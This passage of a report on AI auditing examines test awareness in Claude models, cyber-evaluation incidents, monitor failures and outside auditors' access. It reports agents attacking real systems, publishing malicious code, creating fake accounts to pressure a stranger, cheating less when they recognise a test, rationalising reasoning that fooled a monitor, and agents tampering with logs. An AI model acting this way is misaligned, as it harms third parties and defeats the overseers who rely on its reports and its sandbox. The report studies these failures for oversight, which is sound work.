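cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, in either direction or size. A model might recognise a test and choose a more careful wording, or it might recognise a test and decide not to delete someone's files. Both could count towards the 43%, but only the second would make the audit misleading about safety.

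An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57% to 53%.

If a model recognised 43% of its tests and cheated in only 7% of those, but cheated in 34% of the other tests and of real tasks, its developer would measure a cheating rate of about 22% and underestimate the problem by a third. The two sets of figures come from different tasks, so this illustrates the risk and is not an estimate for Fable 5.2. peralice stresses that the experiment took only a couple of days and that its results are tentative. However, the experiment required no access to the model's internals, and Anthropic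 could run the same comparison throughout its audit.

### The part inspection plays in release decisions

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had interpretability researchers spend several person-weeks on open-ended investigation, by hand and with partly automated tools. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for the model says this work would likely, though not certainly, have found a dangerous goal that was active across many situations. The company does not consider it likely that the work would have found misalignment that appears only in situations the researchers did not study.

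By these two judgements, a clean result is much stronger evidence against a broadly active dangerous goal than against a fault confined to unstudied situations. Suppose that "likely" means an 80% chance of finding the first kind of fault, that investigators have a 10% chance of finding the second, and that they raise no false alarms. Finding nothing then divides the odds of the first kind by five but lowers the odds of the second by only a tenth. Anthropic therefore considers its case against faults of the second kind weaker and assumes that some rare ones remain.

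Anthropic states plainly that it does not understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment based on studying the model alone. It compares the situation to neuroscience, which cannot yet rule out that a person is deceiving someone. The company therefore relies on several kinds of evidence that point the same way:

- earlier, similar models had caused no serious trouble in wide use;
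- its training gave the model little incentive to acquire dangerous goals;
- tests, inspection and monitoring found no sign of such goals;
- the model seemed too unreliable on complex tasks to hide them consistently.

Inspection contributes mainly to the third of these. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "very low but not negligible", and it considers no single line of argument sufficient.

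When no method is reliable alone, it is reasonable to base a decision on several kinds of evidence that agree, as long as they would not all fail together. A model that was better at hiding its goals might weaken several of them at once, because it would behave well in tests, cause no visible trouble in use and write reasoning that looked harmless. Internal inspection is valuable because it might still work on such a model. However, its reliability is hardest to establish in this case, since the experiments with planted faults mostly used weaker models.

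Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows a similar plan with more steps, and its argument about misalignment has eight main claims. Anthropic claims that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. This claim has four parts, and the alignment assessment, which included inspection for Opus 4.6, supports one of them. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

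The published reasons for major changes in Anthropic's decisions do not come from internal inspection. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* explains that the company at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find security flaws in almost any important software. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low" in September.

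The risk rating stayed the same for Mythos 5.2, even though measured awareness of tests had risen to 43%. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating and thinks such decisions usually turn out well, but describes them as ultimately "a function of vibes". Anthropic has not published any link between its scales for awareness and risk, so a reader can't tell whether awareness of 60% or 80% would have changed the rating.

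Inspection has had a clearer effect earlier in development. It can help engineers find faulty training examples, as with the replies in Russian, or decide which tests to make more realistic. A fairly unreliable tool can still be useful for these purposes, because a false lead takes engineers some time to check against the data but does much less harm than false reassurance just before release.

### Selected cases and uncounted misses

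Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their case studies to illustrate what an NLA's text is like, and they are open about its errors. But examples chosen for that can't show how often the method succeeds. Suppose investigators follow up 100 ideas suggested by an NLA, and 95 lead nowhere. The remaining five could still make an impressive set of case studies. Independent checks make it less likely that any one published finding is wrong, but they don't reveal how many other ideas led nowhere.

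Misses are even harder to count when no one knows which problems the model has. A developer can get a partial count from problems found after release, if it checks whether its inspection should have caught them. Exercises with planted faults give another partial count, with the limits already described.

Anthropic chooses the methods, grades the results and decides whether to release the model. Its employees have a commercial interest in a favourable answer, even if they are sincere. Honest mistakes in wording can also mislead readers. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that it had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. An outsider with only the original text could not have known this.

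The system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a contribution from an outside evaluator, METR (2026), which assessed how well the model could carry out AI research. METR used a public-style programming interface and some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary. METR tested the model's abilities, so its work doesn't corroborate the findings about the model's internals.

Anthropic could make its accounts more informative without giving anyone access to the weights. It could publish how many transcripts its investigators examined, how they chose them, how many suspected problems they followed up and how many of those they confirmed. Before an audit, it could also commit to which findings would delay a release. Readers could then put more trust in a clean result, because they would know what the company would have treated as a bad one.

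## Internal inspection after something has gone wrong

Before a release, developers look for faults a model may have. After an incident, investigators already know what the model did, often command by command, and need to explain why. An agent that attacks a stranger's server may have mistaken it for its assigned target, known whose it was and carried on, or never considered whose it was. The logged commands could be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Clearer signs of what is real would help a confused agent but do little about a reckless one. If the agent's instructions gave it no way to abandon an impossible task, they may be the first thing to fix.

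Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident. All four began as exercises in which the model had to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

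### A claim about belief, and its withdrawal

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude's written reasoning regularly called the internet simulated. In September the company withdrew the claim, writing that it should not have made such strong statements about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

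The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public library used by Python programmers. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the results as part of a simulation and ignored whether the rest were real or simulated. When the researchers showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems.

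Some of this gap is reasonable. The original prompt had said there was no internet access, and a model with good grounds to expect a simulation shouldn't abandon that view over one genuine-looking certificate. But it should revise that view as evidence accumulates. Suppose a simulation starts out 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each independent sign is twice as likely on the real internet. After ten signs, the two are about equally likely. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, but it became less likely to acknowledge that they might affect real systems. When the researchers paused the transcript shortly after it had committed to its plan and asked about this, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. By the time it published the software, almost none did.

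Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, which seems fair. It is harder to establish whether the model was also being dishonest, because its answers changed when the researchers described them as private. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of those answers, compared with 13% of ordinary ones.

The reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tested, which reviews transcripts for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in this incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, commands and results, it flagged about 50%. This is a good reason for investigators to read a model's actions before its account of them.

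### Running the incident again

A transcript records one course of events, so it can't show what the model would have done with different information. To find out, Anthropic's researchers returned to chosen points in the transcripts, edited what the model had just read and let it continue many times. When a re-run lasted several turns, another model supplied the tools' replies.

Adding signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan raised the share of re-runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without these signs. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation, since weakening that belief should then have reduced the attacks. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet,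 and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs. This pattern fits a model that goes ahead unless it is certain of doing harm, which is close to what Anthropic means by recklessness.

The re-runs pointed to a different cause for the behavior of Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Opus 4.7 wrote openly that the company was real, but assumed that the exercise covered it. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% to 67%. A banner forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and a firm note from the operator lowered it to zero.

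The clearest example of how a single transcript can mislead came from an unreleased research model. Late in its attack, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. When the researchers re-ran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so someone who read only the original transcript could have thought its safeguard was more dependable than it was.

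Re-runs also have weaknesses. The model starts with a record of its earlier misconduct and may simply continue the pattern. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The simulated replies may also differ from what the real systems would have returned.

### What the activations added

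Anthropic used two tools, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) and the template lens, to look for differences between what the models wrote and what they represented internally. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps", in ordinary text.

| Text examined | Internal signal | How often | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
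| Mythos 5's reasoning, where it calls the environment simulated | Words of doubt (template lens) | 11.6% of positions | 8.2% in matched text |
| Mythos 5's reasoning, where it calls the environment simulated | The environment is real (NLA) | 44 of 234 actions | None reported |
| Mythos 5's answers denying harm | Rationalising (NLA) | 103 of 2,430 answers | None reported |
| Research model's answers that it would spare real targets, followed by continued work on the task | Rationalising (NLA) | 10 of 210 answers | No reliable signal in answers where it stopped |

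Anthropic treats the results for Mythos 5 as inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model had doubts it didn't express. Even that may overstate the evidence. The template lens found a difference of only 3.4 percentage points, and the 44 actions would be more informative if compared with the rate for an agent in a network that really was simulated. The word "real" is also ambiguous in some of the examples. In one, the NLA's text said that a real payment page had loaded, which could mean that the page worked rather than that it belonged to the outside world.

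Anthropic points out that the signs of rationalising also have an innocent interpretation. A model writing an argument for continuing might well have activations that an NLA describes as "building a justification for continuing", whether or not the argument is sincere. The comparison for the research model partly addresses this, but the signal was rare. If the researchers had compared it only with the 15 remaining answers to the same question, they would have had about a 48% chance of finding no signal in those answers even if the underlying rate were the same.

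Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This is slightly surprising, since the July mistake came from believing written reasoning. The re-runs seem to be the strongest evidence in the assessment, because they changed one thing and measured the effect. Anthropic's two main findings, biased reasoning and recklessness, do not depend on the activation evidence. The activations mattered mostly for a further question, whether Mythos 5 represented the truth while writing something else, but they did not settle it.

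### The institute's investigation

In July 2026, a separate incident occurred at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it did so in nine of its 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so the set-up contained no false statement that the network was closed.

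In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October.

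*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the institute's account. When the record of an agent's work grows too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

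With about four additions, most of Mythos 5's responses described an attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 re-runs, so by the rule of three its true rate of stopping is probably below 12%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Anthropic's September result looks more reassuring, because one plain statement completely stopped the model from taking the original route, but the position of the warnings may explain the difference. Anthropic's statement was in the last text the model had processed, while the institute's warnings were in a summary of earlier work, and Anthropic's own experiment with reminders suggests that position has a large effect.

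Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a configuration file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants too. Another was that a responsible test would never involve attacking a real stranger, so the maintainer must be simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable ones. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real, and inferred that the models' drive to finish the task was influencing their reasoning.

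The institute studied a different incident and reached much the same diagnosis as Anthropic, relying heavily on written reasoning and answers to questions. This is useful corroboration, though the two groups had shared and discussed their findings. The gap between what models said and what they did also depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm a real person, but only three clearly showed this gap when asked whether the maintainer was real. The researchers also replaced the original summary's description of the maintainer as a "persona" with neutral language, so their re-runs are better evidence of the model's tendencies than of what happened in July.

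### Why newer models behaved better

Both organisations found that later Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the organisations disagree about the reason, which could be better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

In the institute's set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the improvement.

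Anthropic had argued in September that changes in training were probably responsible, and it supported this with an experiment. The researchers took a version of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and trained a copy with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. In simulated tests, this copy averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This is good evidence that training can change the behaviour, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the extra exercises might also have made the copy better at recognising alignment tests.

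How much the models improved also depends on the test. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs, far above the institute's figures for the same models. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke such actions.

An investigator with the weights could steer a newer model away from the idea of an alignment test and rerun the scenarios, but would have to separate two kinds of recognition that have opposite effects. Suspecting an alignment test generally made models hold back, whereas deciding that the targets were simulated seemed to make Claude models more willing to attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. A detector that counts every internal reference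 to a test would mix the two kinds of recognition.

### Records that agents had altered

All these investigations depend on an accurate transcript. METR, an outside evaluator, could not assume it had one when it investigated the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board, and that agents had tried to tamper with logs while working out how to get cheats past the benchmark's scorer. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

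The six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices changed the explanation of the agents' motive. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal a benchmark's solutions. The investigators concluded from the agents' transcripts and more than 70,000 messages that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Messages between agents have some advantage over answers to an investigator's questions, because the agents wrote them to coordinate their work.

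A falsified transcript can also mislead investigators who read activations, because they normally recompute the activations by running the model on the recorded text. If someone has changed the text, the activations come from a model reading the altered version, and even an accurate NLA would describe something that never happened. Developers would therefore have to store logs where the agents can't write to them. This incident would also be much harder to re-run than Anthropic's, which each involved one agent at a time, because investigators would need to know which messages each agent had read at each moment.

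### What developers need to keep

Storing every activation would take an enormous amount of space, but a developer can recompute them later if it keeps the exact text and the exact weights of the version involved in the incident. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, with an early version of Opus 4.6, and the company found it only in August. It could still question that version because it had kept the weights.

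Anthropic found this incident because it had kept the logs too. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the models had internet access. Staff found that set while assembling material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other incident of similar severity.

The log must also include the context the model was working from at each step. When Mythos 5 continued from a new summary late in its incident, the share of answers acknowledging a possible effect on real systems rose from almost zero to about 40%. An investigator who gave it the full history instead would be studying the model under different conditions. For the same reason, the log must include the model's complete reasoning, its instructions and the tools' replies.

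To trace a fault back to training, investigators need versions of the model saved during training, like the one used in the experiment with extra exercises. The institute had the full reasoning of the models it studied and could run them with their cybersecurity safeguards off, but it says it lacked the information about training needed for a confident explanation. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident. Readers can use it to check the company's interpretation of what the model wrote, but they can't recompute the activations without the weights.

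### An internal cause and the developer's responsibility

If Mythos 5 did mistake strangers for characters in an exercise, Anthropic would still have trained a model prone to that mistake, run it without its usual safeguards and relied on a partner's environment to keep it off the internet. Explaining the harm through the model's internal state doesn't excuse the company, but it can help show which of the company's decisions contributed.

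For the early version of Opus 4.6, much of the evidence points to faults in the set-up. The model accidentally broke its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried eight times to give up, but an error in Anthropic's software prevented it. When the researchers re-ran the research model's incident with a working command for abandoning the task, the model gave up within four turns of losing its target in every re-run. None of the four original prompts specified which systems were in scope. These faults don't fully explain what happened, since both models went on to attack systems unrelated to the exercise.

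For Mythos 5, the most important evidence about responsibility came from Anthropic's records of its own choices. The company had trained one version of the model with early forms of the exercises that teach limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Inspecting the model's activations could not have revealed that decision. Anthropic now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment, though it found no single root cause.

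Internal evidence is more directly relevant to what a developer could have foreseen. Anthropic had reported before release that Mythos 5 seemed to register its reckless actions as transgressive. The company says its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. That may well be true, but a critic could reasonably ask why the company did not follow up the earlier finding by testing how far the recklessness went.

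A developer also has an interest in which internal explanation people accept. Anthropic's July account, in which a badly configured test confused Claude, placed most of the fault outside the model, while its September account placed more of it in the training. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but it was investigating its own product both times. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to establish the motives involved and how training produced them. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four of its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

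## What outside auditors can check

Few external auditors get access as wide as METR's access to Anthropic's incidents. An auditor's access limits what it can establish, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access. The last column of the table shows what each kind would let an auditor do with a model that scores loan applications.

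| Access | What the auditor gets | Use with a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can choose inputs and see outputs | Submit invented applications and compare the decisions |
| Grey-box | Also gets some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations | See how close each application came to approval |
| De facto white-box | Can run any computation on the model, but cannot copy the weights | Train a probe for race, then alter the activations and see whether decisions change |
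| White-box | Has the full system, including the weights | Do the same without going through the lender |
| Outside-the-box | Gets training data, code, documents and internal test results | Find out why the lender chose each variable |

An auditor can combine outside-the-box access with any of the other kinds. Casper and colleagues argue that readers need to know which kind of access an auditor had to interpret the audit properly. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers use the same names for these kinds of access.

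### Why queries alone may fall short

Casper and colleagues' argument against relying on black-box access has five main steps:

1. A model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter.
2. These guesses miss failures that nobody expected, such as a hidden fault that only one phrase triggers.
3. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault.
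4. An auditor who does find a failure can't trace its cause from outputs alone, or study the model separately from the filters around it.
5. Methods that use the weights or activations can find some of the failures that queries miss.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, and models that recognise tests have made the second and third more serious since 2024. The fifth covers several methods, some with much better evidence than others. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. On image models, this works much better than unguided search. It is harder with text, because words can't change by small amounts, but some inputs researchers found this way on open models also defeated the safeguards of GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor can also briefly retrain a copy of the model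 to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

The case for interpretability is weaker. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be strong evidence that it does not pander. But a capable model will almost always represent something the user has just told it, so auditors would rarely get this result. If a classifier could tell, that would not show that the model uses the information. In AuditBench, the tools that helped investigators most used only inputs and outputs. White-box access still seems worth having even if interpretability tools remain unreliable, because auditors can use it in other ways.

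### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access, which lets an auditor query a model, as the minimum for a meaningful audit. They note that the same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so none of these shows conclusively how a particular model behaves. Queries test the model itself and reveal little about trade secrets. An auditor can also reuse the same queries when the developer changes the architecture, whereas many interpretability tools need retraining for each model. In Cen and Alur's analogy, black-box access lets an auditor crash-test a car, and access to the weights lets the auditor inspect every part as well.

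They concede that auditors can learn nothing from queries about a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and that auditors often need more than queries. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about where to start and how much more to require.

They argue that managers can misreport their hiring preferences to an auditor, but that an AI system's answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That guarantee no longer holds for models that recognise tests. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which models adapted their answers to whoever they believed they were talking to, and were more cautious with AI company employees. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had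 recognised the person.

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose a regulator will tolerate three failures in 10,000 uses. If the auditor presumes that the model fails more often than this, the developer needs about 10,000 tests without a failure to overturn the presumption at the usual 5% significance level. If the auditor instead presumes that the model is acceptable, it can pass after only ten tests without a failure, a result that a model failing once in a hundred uses would achieve 90% of the time. How much evidence an audit needs, and therefore how much access, depends partly on which side has the burden of proof.

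Developers have reasons to limit access. A thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Cen and Alur suggest that the training procedure may be the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model. Audits also take staff time. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. They suspect that developers also worry about exposing weak performance or poor risk management, which is plausible but hard to prove.

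### Sharing a model without losing it

Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard. The technical one is an interface that lets auditors run computations on the developer's servers and receive the results. Auditors could develop their methods on a mock version of the model, then submit the code to run on the real one.

Such an interface can still leak the weights. If one step in the network multiplies a list of *d* activations by a matrix of weights, an auditor who records the activations before and after this step for *d* independent inputs can solve for the whole matrix. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to settle the disputes. Casper and colleagues consider it an open research problem to design an interface that is both flexible and secure.

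The physical safeguard is to have auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. The legal safeguards come mainly from financial auditing and include confidentiality agreements, written terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

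Another technical safeguard is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides code and data even from the machine's operator and produces cryptographic evidence of what ran. Tinfoil (2026), a company that promotes this technology, describes an arrangement in which the auditor supplies the test, the developer supplies the weights, and the auditor receives only the results of a computation that both sides approved.

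*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial of this approach at Google DeepMind. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Neither institute could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. An earlier trial by Anthropic and UK AISI used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

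The Gemini trial kept the tests secret, but it was still a black-box evaluation. In principle, the approved computation could include a probe, if its results were too limited to reveal the weights. Auditors would also have to trust the enclave, which in this case ran on Google's own cloud, so enclaves need auditing too. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes checking a similar system at Meta and warns developers never to trust data that the enclave has not measured.

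### What auditors have seen so far

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most evaluators still had no more access than ordinary users. A few government institutes had tried deeper access, such as to internal documents and models' raw reasoning, but access to internals remained "highly limited".

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had somewhat more access in a joint project with OpenAI. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that removing passages about being tested from o3's reasoning raised the model's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. An ordinary user can't edit a model's reasoning, so this experiment needed grey-box access, but it didn't need access to the model's activations.

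Apollo wants external evaluators to get activations too, along with any steering that a developer uses in its own tests, which it calls parity between internal and external evaluators. With the steering that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Apollo could at least have checked whether it reached the same conclusion about the model as Anthropic did. Apollo would benefit from the access it recommends, but that doesn't weaken its argument for parity.

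For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored these models. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It takes no payment for such work, but it depends on good relations with the companies for access.

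Testing only a finished model would miss risks that arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators should work inside the company with the same access as employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that they have company equipment and workspace.

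Three weeks later, METR published its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

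Critics quoted by Krywko expected problems like these. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, predicted that redactions would be political and commercial decisions, and said embedding auditors among staff was likely to cause "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. It is hard for auditors to work closely with staff and stay independent of them, so embedded evaluators will probably need to rotate or report to someone outside the company.

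Government testers depend on the companies' cooperation too. The UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release. The UK institute has a team that studies activations, with an early focus on detecting models that deliberately underperform. For its alignment tests, the institute built a tool that simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company and tests behaviour without reading activations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that in September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time, while similar American organisations had access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern within the British government.

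No outside body appears to have published an inspection of a leading closed model's activations. That could change soon, because METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal tools, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

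### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The last column gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | Typical access | Feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Queries to several versions of one model, raw reasoning and a few internal documents, usually for some weeks | Already |
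| 2. Moderate | Grey-box access, logs, safety documents and staff interviews, for months | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | White-box access to all models, for years, with authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous access, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

Level 1 auditors can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but they accept most of the company's statements without checking them and can't detect intentional concealment. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first audits of this kind. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and may use the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance. Audits don't include comprehensive interpretability research until level 3. At the highest level, auditors aim to rule out significant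 deception by the company itself.

The scheme sensibly combines access with time, authority and knowledge of the organisation, since an auditor might learn very little from a week with the weights. But the levels describe the effort behind an audit, not its accuracy. An auditor could have full access to a model for years and still rely on probes that miss unfamiliar kinds of deception. Auditors working at level 3 would therefore need to report their tools' error rates as well as the audit's level.

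### Findings that outsiders cannot repeat

Outsiders can test a released model's behaviour themselves, as peralice did with Claude Fable 5.2, but they can't test claims about a closed model's activations. For those claims, they see only what the developer publishes, and the developer has chosen the model version, tool, examples and wording.

Anthropic found that awareness of tests shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts. Readers have no way to check whether a lower cut-off score or a different tool would have given a very different figure.

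Readers' impression of a model also depends on how its developer describes its behavior. Anthropic published both a harsh and a charitable description of how Opus 4.6 handled the rigged tool result, but another company could publish only one.

Even when a developer is honest, accepted methods can yield conflicting explanations of the same behaviour, as Mahale found with GPT-2. A dishonest developer could make matters worse by making an explanation look acceptable without changing the model.

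### Testing the methods on open models

Outsiders can repeat an analysis in full when a developer releases a model's weights. They can then find out how often a method fails, even if they can't check a particular finding about a closed model. Lek and colleagues could measure confabulation independently only because Anthropic had released natural language autoencoders for open models. Otherwise, readers would have had only Anthropic's estimates.

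Outsiders can also develop new methods on open models. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), researchers from Pivotal Research, Waseda University and Apollo trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect whether it was treating a prompt as a test. They also checked whether the probes worked on other datasets. An auditor could develop such a method on an open model and submit the code to be run on a closed one, much as Casper and colleagues suggest doing with mock models.

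An interpretability tool's error rates on an open model may not apply to a closed one. The closed model may be larger, its developer may have trained a better tool for it, and it may hide information that a weaker model does not. To measure the tool's accuracy on the closed model, the auditor would still need examples from that model with known answers.

### Proving which model the auditor saw

An audit is of little use to customers if it examines a different model from the one they use. For example, Anthropic trained a version of Mythos 5 that it did not release, and even an accurate audit of that version would have described a model that no customer used.

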